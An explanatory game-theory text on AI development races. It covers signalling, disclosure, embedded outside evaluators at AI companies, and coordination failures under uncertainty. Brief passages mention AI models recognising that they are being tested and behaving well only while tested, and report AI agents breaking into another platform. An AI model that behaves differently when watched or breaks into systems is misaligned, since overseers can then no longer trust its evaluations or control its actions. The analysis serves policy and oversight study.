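Talk about types has the same problem as talk about plans. A committed releaser gets 3 if B takes it for an ordinary developer and waits, and 2 otherwise, so it will claim to be ordinary. But Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that talk can convey something if the speaker wants to exaggerate only slightly. Suppose a developer's safety margin is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the developer wants a regulator to believe that it is 0.1 higher than it is. (A much higher estimate would bring obligations the developer could not meet.)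 Exact claims are useless, because the regulator would discount them and the developer would inflate them further. Now suppose the developer can report only one of two grades, below 0.3 or above 0.3, and the regulator estimates the margin as the average for that grade, 0.15 or 0.65. A developer at exactly 0.3 would like the regulator to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both averages. Every developer below 0.3 therefore prefers the low grade and every developer above it prefers the high one, so nobody lies and the regulator can believe the grade.

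### Paying to be believed

Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market shows how an informed player can reveal information more credibly through actions than through talk. Employers cannot see which applicants are able, but able people find education easier. A degree can then prove ability even if the course taught nothing, because less able people would not find it worth the effort. This outcome is a *separating equilibrium*, in which different types act differently, so observers can tell them apart. If all types act alike, observers cannot learn a player's type from its actions, and the equilibrium is called a *pooling equilibrium*.

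Suppose A can let outside evaluators into its offices, which lowers its payoff by k because of staff time, disruption and the risk of leaks. Only A's type is in doubt. B is an ordinary developer and thinks there is a 40 percent chance that A is a committed releaser and a 60 percent chance that it is cautious, meaning that it has the ordinary payoffs. Without further evidence, B releases and A gets 2 whatever its type. If B becomes convinced that A is cautious, B waits. Leaving k aside, a cautious A then waits too and gets 4, a gain of 2. A committed releaser would release and get 3, a gain of only 1.

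Any k between 1 and 2 separates the types. At k = 1.5, a cautious developer gets 2.5 by admitting evaluators and 2 by refusing. A committed releaser would get 1.5 by admitting them, so it refuses. B can therefore infer A's type from whether A admits evaluators, without reading their reports.

When k is above 2, even a cautious developer refuses. B learns nothing from the refusal and releases, as it would have done anyway.

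Bluffing becomes worthwhile when k is below 1, but the signal can still be partly informative. At k = 0.8, if B waited every time it saw evaluators, every committed releaser would admit them and B's estimate would return to 40 percent. In one equilibrium, three quarters of committed releasers admit evaluators, which lowers B's estimate to exactly one third, and B waits 80 percent of the time. Cautious developers still come out ahead, with an average payoff of 2.4. If k is below two thirds, B would wait too rarely for a cautious developer to risk waiting, so the signal is worthless.

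If B had initially been less suspicious, a low k could be wasteful instead. If B puts the chance that A is committed at 20 percent, B is willing to wait without any evidence. But if B treats a refusal to pay as proof of bad intent, both types of A will pay a small k to avoid suspicion, and B will learn nothing from the payment.

Separation is not guaranteed even when k lies between 1 and 2. If no developer ever admits evaluators, B may infer nothing when one unexpectedly does, in which case no developer has a reason to go first. Game theorists often reject this outcome because a committed releaser would lose by admitting evaluators even if B then believed it was cautious. B should therefore conclude that only a cautious developer would admit them. Real observers may need this reasoning explained to them.

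So far k has been the same for both types, but admitting evaluators should be worse for a developer with something to hide. Let d be the chance that evaluators discover a bluff and succeed in telling B, and assume they never wrongly accuse a cautious developer. A bluffer then expects to gain 1 − d before subtracting k, so bluffing is not worthwhile when k is greater than 1 − d. If k is 0.5, the evaluators separate the types as long as they would expose more than half of all bluffs. An inspection with a low k can therefore separate the types as well as one with a high k, provided that the inspectors have enough access to detect bluffs and are free to report them.

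### When silence counts as bad news

Unlike talk, evidence that others can check is something a developer can withhold but cannot fake. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that withholding it may achieve nothing. Suppose a safety test gives scores of 1 to 4, all equally likely, and each developer can publish its score or keep quiet. If rivals assumed that a silent developer was average, at 2.5, those with a 3 or a 4 would publish. The silent ones would then average 1.5, so those with a 2 would publish as well. Only developers with a 1 would stay silent, so rivals could infer their score. Economists call this *unravelling*, and if it worked for AI, nobody would need to compel disclosure.

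One obstacle to unravelling is that some developers may have no evidence to disclose. Suppose half of all developers never ran the test and cannot prove that they didn't. If developers with a 3 or a 4 publish, the silent ones average about 2.2, because many of them have no score. A developer with a 2 is then better off staying silent, so unravelling stops there.

Publication may also give away secrets. A developer will then publish only if it values the good impression more than the secrets. If it publishes nothing, a rival cannot tell whether the developer is protecting a method or hiding a failure.

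Unravelling also requires everyone to agree on what counts as good news. A test showing that a model can find software vulnerabilities may please customers and alarm a competitor. In the race models, a developer that reveals it is almost level with its rival may cause both to cut corners on safety. A strong developer may therefore stay silent about its capabilities to avoid intensifying the race, while a weak one may do so to avoid embarrassment.

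### Exaggerating strength and resolve

In a 1995 article on why rational states go to war, James Fearon set out another reason states have to mislead one another. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100, each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won, and A would win 60 percent of the time. A expects 50 from fighting and B expects 30, so both would prefer any division that gives A between 50 and 70. But if B thinks A has only a 30 percent chance of winning, B expects 60 from fighting and will concede at most 40. A refuses and they fight, although an honest exchange of information would have removed their disagreement about the odds.

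A cannot credibly tell B how strong it is, because a weaker A would make the same claim to get a better deal. A may not be able to show B its strength either, because B can prepare for a weapon once it understands how the weapon works. Claims about *resolve*, a state's willingness to bear the costs of a conflict, are also hard to believe, because every state wants its rival to think it would rather fight than concede.

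Whether a player gains by faking caution or commitment depends on the game. In the release game, a committed releaser wants to look cautious. But if releasing alone were worth 5 and releasing together were worth −1 to each developer, B would wait if it thought A was sure to release, so a cautious A would want to look committed. A government official who declares that a country will never slow down may be describing its plans or trying to make others give way. An analyst who assumes that statements of intent always exaggerate caution, or always exaggerate resolve, will misread some of them.

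Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, find that when both early advances and final victory are very valuable, a leader will share discoveries in return for a laggard's restraint only if the laggard is close enough to force a deal. Their model assumes that both players know the size of the gap between them. If they did not, the laggard would have a reason to exaggerate its progress.

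Stafford and Trager also show why promising money would work less well than sharing knowledge. Once the leader was far enough ahead, it would have no reason to keep paying, and a laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal at the start. Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard able to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to comply.

In later work Fearon distinguished two ways to make a threat or promise believable. A state can *sink costs*, as A does when it pays k whatever happens next, or it can *tie its hands* by arranging to suffer if it breaks its word. A public pledge is an attempt to tie one's hands. It does no harm to a player that keeps its word but a great deal to one that doesn't, provided somebody notices the breach and punishes it.

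### System cards and outside evaluators

When developers release a major model, they usually publish a *system card*, which describes the tests they ran and the results. A deceptive developer could imitate an honest card with little extra effort. It could do so without lying, by leaving out a test the model failed or choosing not to run one it might fail. The card is most informative when it contains bad news, because a bluffer would have no reason to volunteer it.

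Tests by outsiders are harder to imitate, but until recently the outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists the weaknesses of this arrangement. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using the model internally, well before release, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. A company that wanted to bluff would only have to make one version of one model look good for a few weeks. Some reviews have gone further. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed an earlier risk report by Anthropic, the company gave it unpublished internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees.

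In September 2026 the companies promised much more. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Sam Altman, who heads its competitor OpenAI, made the same pledge that day (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Both companies also accepted outside assessment under a White House accord. Outsiders could infer little about any one company from its signature, because developers with very different intentions could sign the same text.

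The drawbacks of these promises became clearer when the parties negotiated the terms. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors included time to fix problems before publication. This delay protects users from flaws that attackers could exploit, but it also leaves a rival's doubts unresolved for longer.

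Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. The terms differ a good deal.

| | What the evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | Six people with access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Findings that Anthropic cannot veto. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
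| **Apollo Research at OpenAI** | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and staff | Two reports, subject to redactions. Claims based on talks with employees need OpenAI's attestation or independent proof |
| **Transluce at OpenAI** | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected evaluations. OpenAI decides on further requests | A report subject to redactions, with no results about models used only inside OpenAI |

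A deceptive developer that accepted Anthropic's terms would have to keep incriminating material away from six people who work in its offices and use its internal systems. Clubic reports that Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with these six as they would with a colleague. Many employees would have to take part in the deception, and any of them might reveal it. This makes the commitment hard to fake, and it is the best evidence so far that one of these pledges had substance.

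Rivals and the public see much less than the evaluators do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states METR's main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A cautious developer has as much reason to do this as a deceptive one, so the redactions are not evidence of a bluff. But readers cannot check the redacted evidence and must rely on METR's judgement, and METR reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

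A bluffer could imitate OpenAI's terms more easily. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the access as "not comparable" to an employee's, and OpenAI must approve the individual evaluators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will also choose which employees Apollo Research may speak to. A bluffer could use this control to steer evaluators towards well-behaved models and well-briefed staff. Other terms would make bluffing harder. Transluce will see models' unedited reasoning and many records from past training and tests, which would be laborious to falsify, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report without redactions.

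The assessors' right to disclose the limits on their access may matter more than any single item of access. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. If OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said, Apollo Research can say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats such "meta-transparency" as an essential part of the agreement. In the test score example, weak developers could hide because nobody knew whether they had a score. They can no longer hide this way if an assessor reports that evidence exists and that the company withheld it. The company can still claim to be protecting a secret, so unravelling restarts only to the extent that outsiders can judge whether that claim is plausible.

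Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) consider the programme far short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the choice of assessors and hopes that the pilot will lead to the access originally promised. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027. Criticism is the only known consequence of the shortfall so far, and if there are no others, the September pledge did not bind OpenAI very tightly. The shortfall does not show that OpenAI is deceptive, however, because a cautious developer that valued its secrets very highly would also refuse employee-level access, just as both types refuse when k is above 2.

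Access is also of limited use without enough people and time. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated, with a total of six days on site. Mother Jones quotes them as saying they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement they considered much worse than human researchers'. In the terms of the earlier example, an overwhelmed evaluator has a low d even with full access.

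An evaluator may also hesitate to report a problem it finds, because companies choose their evaluators and may not invite back one that embarrasses them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. Anthropic is developing a tier of narrower reviews that evaluators may publish only with its approval. A bluffing company could agree to such a review and suppress a bad result, unless outsiders knew the review had taken place.

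Evaluators examine whether models misbehave and whether safeguards would catch them. In the release game, however, B wants to know whether A would hold back a profitable model if B did the same. Even a thorough and candid assessment that finds good safeguards is evidence of that only if careful developers are also the ones willing to wait.

Evaluators that work with more than one company might eventually help with B's question. Farrell and Rabin note that a mediator can promise to reveal part of one player's information only if the other player's information meets some condition, which is hard to arrange in ordinary conversation. METR, which has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, could in principle announce that both had met a testing standard and say nothing if either had not, so that neither exposed a weakness alone. But if both knew about the arrangement, a developer that had met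 the standard would learn from the silence that its rival had not. Nobody has announced such a scheme, and it would need an exception to the confidentiality rules that keep one client's information away from work for others.

### Testing an AI agent before dealing with it

When the other player is software, a developer or state may be able to predict it by running a copy. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Sauerberg et al., 2025) studies when this makes both sides better off. In its main example, Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000. If she trusts it and it cooperates, each side gains $20,000. If it cheats, she loses $100,000 and Bob gains $100,000. If she walks out, both get nothing. The robot would always do better by cheating if Alice trusted it, so without further information she walks out.

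Suppose Alice can pay 2 to learn exactly what the robot will do. She would trust it after a good result. But if Bob always sent an honest robot, she would skip the test and trust it blindly, which would tempt Bob to send a cheating one. In the equilibrium for these payoffs, both players randomize, with Alice testing 80 percent of the time and Bob sending a cheating robot 2 percent of the time. Alice gains 17.6 on average and Bob gains 20, so both do much better than if she had walked out.

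This result depends on Alice's test predicting the robot's actual choice. If the robot chooses using a random number that Alice cannot foresee, her test reveals only how *likely* it is to cooperate. Bob can then send a robot that cooperates slightly more than 83.3 percent of the time, just often enough to make trusting it worthwhile. Alice gains almost nothing from trusting this robot, too little to cover the cost of the test, so she stops testing, and the only equilibrium is for her to walk out. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this weaker kind of test cannot help in any game where the robot sees the tester's move before acting.

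The weaker test can help if Alice can trust the robot partially and the robot cannot tell partial from full trust. In Kovařík and colleagues' example, partial trust gives each side 10 if the robot cooperates, and Alice loses only 25 if it cheats. If the robot cooperated less than about 88 percent of the time, she would switch to partial trust after testing it, which Bob wants to avoid. He therefore has to offer a robot reliable enough to give her an expected gain of about 6. If the cost of the test is low enough, both sides profit. Kovařík and colleagues find similar benefits in some games that combine trust with coordination, but they also prove that there is probably no efficient general method for deciding whether testing helps in a given game.

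Limited deployment is a practical form of partial trust. A ministry that buys an AI agent could give it a small budget or narrow permissions, without letting the agent detect how much was at stake. The model assumes, however, that the tested copy behaves as the deployed one will. An agent that recognises a test can cooperate during it and cheat afterwards, a weakness that Apollo Research also describes in safety testing. The supplier must also deploy the version the buyer tested.

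Rivals may learn how a laboratory's model will behave by simulating it, but they cannot simulate the whole laboratory to learn whether its executives will release the next model early. If the executives handed that decision to software that a rival could inspect, the rival could check the release rule, but it would still need proof that the executives could not override it.

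## Beliefs about beliefs: why a shared wish to wait can fail

Suppose outside evaluators have convinced A that B is an ordinary developer. A is ordinary too, but B has no such evidence about A and thinks there is a 40 percent chance that A is a committed releaser. That is more than one third, so B releases. If A knows what B believes, A releases as well, because waiting alone would give it 0 instead of 2. A has no doubts about B's motives, but it releases because of a second-order belief, its belief about what B believes about A.

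Correcting B's mistake may not be enough to make both wait. Even if B has since seen A's accounts and is certain that A is ordinary, A still releases if it thinks there is a 40 percent chance that B still suspects it. B would like to wait, but if it thinks the chance that A reasons this way is above one third, it should release too. The same argument works at every level. Each step needs only a probability above one third, so a doubt that is small overall can still cause a release. If B thinks there is a 40 percent chance that A thinks there is a 40 percent chance that B thinks there is a 40 percent chance that A is committed, B releases, even though 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 is only 6.4 percent.

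### The full hierarchy

A's first-order belief assigns probabilities to the facts that determine the payoffs, such as whether B is committed. Its second-order belief assigns probabilities to combinations of those facts and B's first-order beliefs, because B's beliefs may be related to whether B is committed. Its third-order belief adds B's second-order beliefs, and so on without end. The only restriction is that different levels must assign the same probability to any event they both cover.

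Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved in 1985 that this endless list completely describes a player's type, as Morris and Shin (2000) explain in *Global Games*. A consistent list fixes a probability for every possible combination of the facts and the rival's own complete list, which is what a type does in Harsanyi's lottery. Harsanyi's method can therefore represent any consistent pattern of beliefs. The drawback is that an analyst who writes down two or three types has assumed something about every level of the hierarchy, including levels nobody could measure.

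In games played over time, the hierarchy of beliefs appears even if the players start with identical beliefs, because each then makes private observations. Li, Hammar and colleagues (2024) write in *Conjectural Online Learning with First-order Beliefs in Asymmetric Information Stochastic Games* that most algorithms for solving such games avoid this problem by assuming that the players share a belief. They consider this assumption unrealistic for most practical purposes. They tested their own method on defending a computer network against intruders. Each player keeps only a first-order belief, guesses the opponent's strategy from a list of candidates, and revises the guess as evidence comes in. The guess settles on the candidate that best fits what the player sees, but this may be the wrong one even if the true strategy is on the list, because the opponent acts on beliefs that the player cannot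 observe.

### The e-mail game

In the examples so far, somebody had a sizeable doubt at a fairly low level. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that a doubt can prevent coordination no matter how many levels up it is.

His example can be adapted to the release game. There is a 1 percent chance that A is a committed releaser because its investors have forced it to launch, and only A learns whether they have. B is always ordinary. If A is free to wait, its computer automatically sends B a message to that effect. B's computer automatically confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 1 percent chance of being lost. Each developer sees how many messages its own computer has sent and then chooses whether to wait or release.

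If A is committed, its computer sends nothing and A releases.

If B has received nothing, either A is committed (probability 0.01), or A is free to wait and its first message was lost (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). B therefore puts the chance that A is committed at 0.01/0.0199, or 50.25 percent. It expects A to wait with a probability of at most 49.75 percent, so it releases.

Next, suppose A is free to wait, has sent its first message and has received no confirmation. Either the message was lost (probability 0.01), or it arrived and B's confirmation was lost (probability 0.0099). A assigns a 50.25 percent probability to the first case, in which B has received nothing and releases, so A releases too.

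If B has confirmed once and heard nothing more, it faces the same figures. There is a 50.25 percent chance that its confirmation went missing, in which case A is in the position just described and releases, so B releases too. The odds never improve, because a reply can go missing only if the message before it got through, so a developer that hears nothing back always finds it slightly more likely that its own message was lost. Both developers therefore release no matter how many messages they have exchanged. They do so even though it takes a hundred messages on average for one to go missing, which means they will usually know that A is free to wait, know that the other knows it, and so on for dozens of levels.

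Rubinstein called the example paradoxical, and it is more so because waiting would be an equilibrium if the developers exchanged no messages. B would then put the chance that A is committed at 1 percent. A single message with no confirmation would also work, because B would wait if it arrived, and A, knowing that 99 percent of messages arrive, would wait after sending it. Waiting fails when confirmations can continue without end, because each developer then has a new reason to worry whenever the exchange stops. Developers that set up a hotline would do better to agree in advance that one confirmation is the last.

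*Faulty Communication*, a later paper on variations of the game, suggests that such repairs may not always be available. It shows that the failure persists when messages are timed more realistically, and when there are more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. The failure may persist even if the players can choose whether to send a message.

### How much shared belief is enough

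Common knowledge would solve the problem, but developers rarely have it in the strict sense. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) proposed a weaker requirement that replaces "knows" with "believes with probability at least p". A fact is *common p-belief* if both players believe it with probability at least p, both believe with probability at least p that they both do, and so on.

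*Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (Oyama, 2015) sets out how common p-belief can support an equilibrium. Suppose an action is a player's best choice whenever the player assigns probability at least p to the rival choosing the corresponding action. Then an equilibrium exists in which both players choose those actions whenever the payoffs are common p-belief. In the release game, waiting is a best choice when the rival waits with probability at least 2/3, so both developers can wait if it is common 2/3-belief that both are ordinary.

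The e-mail game fails this test because belief falls to 49.75 percent at the point where the messages stop. It would pass if waiting required less confidence. If liability for accidents cut the payoff from releasing alone from 3 to 1, waiting would be the better choice whenever the rival waited with probability at least 2/5. B could then wait even if it had received no message, and so could everyone further along the chain. The same legal change also made announcements of waiting credible.

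Another solution is to tell both developers at once. Suppose a regulator announces publicly that A is free to wait, and each developer that hears the announcement thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the other heard it too. It is then common 0.9-belief that both heard it, which is more than enough. Neither developer is in the position of the B that received nothing, which is where the unravelling starts. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) reaches a similar result with a mediator who informs both players in the same way, rather than informing one and leaving it to tell the other. Coordination succeeds if messages are lost rarely enough, and how rarely depends on the payoffs. In the release game, a developer that has received the mediator's report can wait if the other copy had at least a two-in-three chance of arriving.

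Many levels of confident belief do not substitute for common p-belief. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) gives an example that fits the release game. There are six equally likely states of the world, and the true state is 3. A is ordinary in states 1, 2 and 3 and committed in states 4, 5 and 6. A recognises states 3 and 4 but cannot tell 1 from 2 or 5 from 6. B is always ordinary and learns only whether the state is in {1, 3, 4} or {2, 5, 6}.

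B thinks there is a two-thirds chance that A is ordinary (states 1 and 3), and a two-thirds chance that A knows B thinks this (states 3 and 4). Every longer statement of the form "B believes that A believes that B believes" also holds with a probability of at least two thirds. Yet both developers release. In states 2, 5 and 6, B releases because it thinks A is probably committed. When A cannot tell state 1 from state 2, it therefore thinks B will release with probability one half, so A releases. A might then wait only in state 3, which B thinks has a probability of only one third, so B releases too.

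B's two beliefs depend on different states, and although each is probably true, they are probably not both true. A poll that asked executives about each level of belief separately could therefore yield reassuring answers at every level even though the conditions for waiting were not met.

### A global game of release

Automatic confirmations are an unusual way for firms to communicate, but ordinary measurement error can produce a similar failure in a *global game*. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) defined this as one in which chance draws the payoffs from a range of possibilities and each player observes them with a little private noise.

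To put the release game in this form, let each player receive t for releasing alone and t − 1 for releasing together. Waiting together still gives each player 4, and waiting alone gives 0. In the original table, t = 3.

Suppose first that t is common knowledge. Each developer should then wait if t is below 1 and release if t is above 4, no matter what the other does. For t from 1 to 4, it is an equilibrium for both to wait and also for both to release.

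Now suppose each developer has only its own estimate of t, with a small error that is independent of its rival's, and that neither had any idea of t before making the estimate. Suppose also that B releases when its estimate is above some cutoff k and waits when it is below. If A's estimate is exactly k, B's is equally likely to be higher or lower, so A expects B to wait with probability 1/2. For A, waiting is then worth 4 × 1/2 = 2. Releasing is worth k half the time and k − 1 the other half, or k − 1/2 on average. If k is also A's cutoff, A must be indifferent at that point, so

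k − 1/2 = 2, and k = 2.5.

This makes 2.5 the only cutoff the developers could share, but they might not be using a cutoff at all. Morris and Shin rule out every other strategy by eliminating bad choices in rounds. A developer with an estimate above 4 releases. A developer with an estimate just under 4 therefore thinks there is nearly an even chance that its rival's estimate is above 4 and the rival will release. Waiting is then worth about 2 at most and releasing about 3.5, so this developer also releases. This lowers the boundary for releasing, and the same reasoning applies just under each new boundary until it reaches 2.5. Similarly, developers with estimates below 1 wait, so those just above 1 wait too, and the boundary for waiting rises to 2.5.

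At t = 3, two developers with accurate estimates both release and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both waited. Each is nearly sure that the true payoffs allow an equilibrium in which both wait. More accurate estimates do not help as long as some private error remains. When t is above 4, a developer would release whatever its rival did, and the fear of meeting such a rival leads developers to release even at values of t that neither thinks are anywhere near 4. According to Morris and Shin, van Damme linked this effect to the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 analysis of surprise attack, in which each side considers striking because the other might.

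For games with two players and two actions, van Damme and Carlsson proved that when the noise is tiny, players end up at the *risk-dominant* equilibrium. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium where each player takes the action that is better against a rival equally likely to take either action. In the release game, releasing is risk-dominant when c > h. Since c is now t − 1 and h is now 4 − t, this happens when t > 2.5.

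A single prediction lets an analyst work out what a policy would do. Suppose a government guaranteed a payoff of 1.5, perhaps through purchases, to any developer that waited alone. At the cutoff, waiting would then be worth (4 + 1.5)/2 = 2.75, and the cutoff would rise to 3.25. At t = 3, both developers would wait, and the government would rarely have to pay. If t were common knowledge, it would be an equilibrium for both to wait with or without the guarantee, so an analyst who assumed common knowledge might see little reason to offer it.

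### How far to trust the prediction

The derivation assumed that neither developer knew anything about t beforehand, so neither could tell whether its estimate was higher or lower than its rival's. This assumption no longer holds when there is public information. Suppose a regulator publishes an estimate that t is 3, and errors are normally distributed, with a standard error of 0.2 for the regulator's estimate and 0.1 for each developer's private estimate. Waiting is then an equilibrium again, alongside releasing, even though the developers' estimates are twice as accurate as the regulator's. A developer whose private estimate is 3.2 now suspects that it has overestimated t and that its rival's estimate is lower, so it has some reason to expect the rival to wait.

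The precision of the announcement matters. With a standard error of 0.3, the same public estimate of 3 would leave releasing as the only outcome and would lower the developers' cutoff. The developers would learn that t is probably above 2.5, but the estimate would be too imprecise for them to rely on each other to wait. Morris and Shin point out that people also learn from public news what others are likely to believe, which is why financial markets can react strongly when a central banker repeats something traders already know.

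The developers could pool their estimates more easily by talking to each other. Morris and Shin report that two players can share their estimates honestly and reach the efficient outcome if neither gains from persuading the other to cooperate while intending not to cooperate itself. In the release game, each developer does gain from this, so neither can rely on the other to be fully honest, although partly informative talk may still help.

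A deeper objection concerns the hierarchy of beliefs that the model assumes. In 2007 Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved that when several choices survive this kind of elimination, changing the players' beliefs only at very high levels, or only by tiny amounts, can make any one of those choices the only survivor. Their result requires a range of possible payoffs wide enough that each action could be the best one regardless of what others do.

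In the release game, a chain of 40 percent suspicions that the rival is a committed releaser makes both developers release. By the same reasoning, a chain of 70 percent beliefs that the rival is legally bound to wait would make both wait. Two pairs of developers could have the same beliefs through the first hundred levels, yet the first pair would be certain to release and the second certain to wait. No analyst could tell the pairs apart by interviewing them. The global game therefore gets its unique answer by assuming the kind of belief hierarchy that results when everyone measures the same quantity with a small error.

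The assumption is more reasonable than this makes it sound, because in symmetric global games with two actions, the answer does not depend on the shape of the error once the error is small. There is also more reason to worry about release than to hope for waiting. Releasing is a best choice even when the rival releases with probability as low as 1/3, and Morris cites a 1997 result he proved with Atsushi Kajii that applies to beliefs below 1/2. If both developers are ordinary with prior probability 0.99, each knows its own payoffs, and they share a common prior, then with probability at least 0.98 it is common 1/3-belief that both are ordinary. There is therefore always an equilibrium in which both release at least 98 percent of the time, however information is spread between them. The e-mail game shows that waiting has no such guarantee.

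Players also probably don't reason through so many rounds. With a standard error of 0.1, the boundary falls from 4 to about 3.8 in the second round and 3.6 in the third, and it takes ten rounds to rule out waiting at an estimate of 3. With a standard error of 1, three rounds are enough. Players therefore need the most steps of reasoning when their information is best, and people in experiments usually manage only a few. But players can reach the same answer without the rounds. Morris and Shin describe a shortcut in which a player estimates t, treats every possible share of cooperating rivals as equally likely, and picks the better action. With one rival, this means assuming an even chance that it waits, which a cautious executive might well do without having heard of game theory.

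### What people did in the laboratory

*The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) tested these predictions with groups of 15 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona. Heinemann's slides, *Speculative Attacks and the Theory of Global Games*, give the design and the results of all 29 sessions.

In each decision, a student chose between a safe action that always paid 20 (or 50, in half the rounds) and a risky action that paid Y if enough others also chose it and nothing otherwise. The computer drew Y at random between 10 and 90. The higher Y was, the fewer participants the risky action needed. At Y = 50, it needed 5 of the 15 participants in the easier version and 8 in the harder one. In 14 sessions everyone saw Y, while in the other 15 sessions each student saw a private figure within 10 of Y. A standard session had 16 rounds of ten decisions, and students learned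 the results after each round.

The risky action corresponds to waiting in the release game, since it has a high payoff only if others choose it too. A low threshold for choosing it means the group cooperated readily. The table compares the average thresholds with the lowest threshold that would make sense for a perfectly coordinated group and with the thresholds the global game predicts.

| Safe payoff and version | Perfect coordination | Predicted, Y public | Observed, Y public | Predicted, private figures | Observed, private figures |
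|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, easier | 20 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 32.4 | 29.7 |
| 20, harder | 20 | 44.0 | 37.6 | 41.8 | 41.8 |
| 50, easier | 50 | 60.0 | 52.8 | 61.0 | 55.3 |
| 50, harder | 50 | 64.0 | 53.2 | 66.0 | 57.0 |

(The slides' summary gives 54.04 for the last figure, but the ten sessions listed there average 57.04.)

More than 90 percent of students behaved as if they had a threshold, even when information was public and the theory allows many other patterns. Thresholds rose when the safe action paid more or the risky one needed more participants, as the global game predicts. But students cooperated more than predicted in seven of the eight comparisons, and about as much as predicted in the eighth. Private information made them somewhat less cooperative, raising the threshold by 3.6 points on average.

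Public information did not make behaviour noticeably harder to predict, although in theory it should allow several outcomes. People who knew Y behaved much like people who had only a private estimate of it, which suggests that people still worry about what others will do even when information is public.

Two developers that behaved like these students would go on waiting at some values of t above 2.5, though the experiment cannot show whether 3 would be among them. The students also had the advantage of facing the same kind of decision 160 times and seeing how many others had cooperated, whereas a laboratory releases a few major models a year. People may also be more cautious about relying on others when more is at stake. In one session with private information and much larger payments, the threshold in the harder version was about 56 with a safe payoff of 20 and between 63 and 65 with a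 safe payoff of 50, compared with 42 and 57 in ordinary sessions. A single session is only weak evidence, however.

Later work supports the view that the shortcut describes what people do better than the rounds of elimination. The two give the same answer in symmetric games, so experiments with those games cannot show which is more accurate. Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, used games in which players had different payoffs and the two gave different answers. The shortcut predicted individual choices better. Developers usually have different payoffs, so an analyst forecasting their behaviour should probably start with the shortcut.

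### Fear between rivals

In a global game, both developers estimate the same quantity. But a rival's gain from releasing often depends on its own debts, ambitions or domestic politics, which are unrelated to anyone else's. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, show that fear can spread in this case too. In their model, each of two governments decides whether to acquire new weapons. Nearly every type of government would prefer that neither did, but would arm if it thought the other was likely enough to. A few types would arm regardless.

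Those few are certain to arm. Some other types are so nervous that even this small risk makes them arm. Types that are slightly less nervous then face a larger risk, so they arm too, and so on. If the distribution of types meets a certain condition, an arms race occurs with probability one in the only equilibrium, however rare the types that started it are.

Suppose that in the release game each developer's t is private and independent of the other's, with every value from 1 to 4.03 equally likely. About 1 percent of developers have a t above 4 and release whatever they expect their rival to do. A developer with t = 3.98 releases if it thinks its rival has more than a 0.7 percent chance of releasing. That chance is already about 1 percent, so it releases too. Each round of this reasoning adds about 1 percent of the remaining developers to those that release. After 70 rounds more than half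 release, and eventually all of them do.

If instead 1 percent of developers had a t above 4 and the rest had a t between 2.9 and 3.1, fear would not spread. Even the most nervous of the rest would wait unless it thought its rival was at least 30 percent likely to release. For the same reason, a few committed releasers did no harm when all the other developers were ordinary. Uncertainty about how nervous a rival is can therefore be more dangerous than a small chance that the rival is committed to releasing. Evidence that narrows the range of a rival's likely payoffs could stop fear from spreading even if it left the chance of a committed releaser unchanged.

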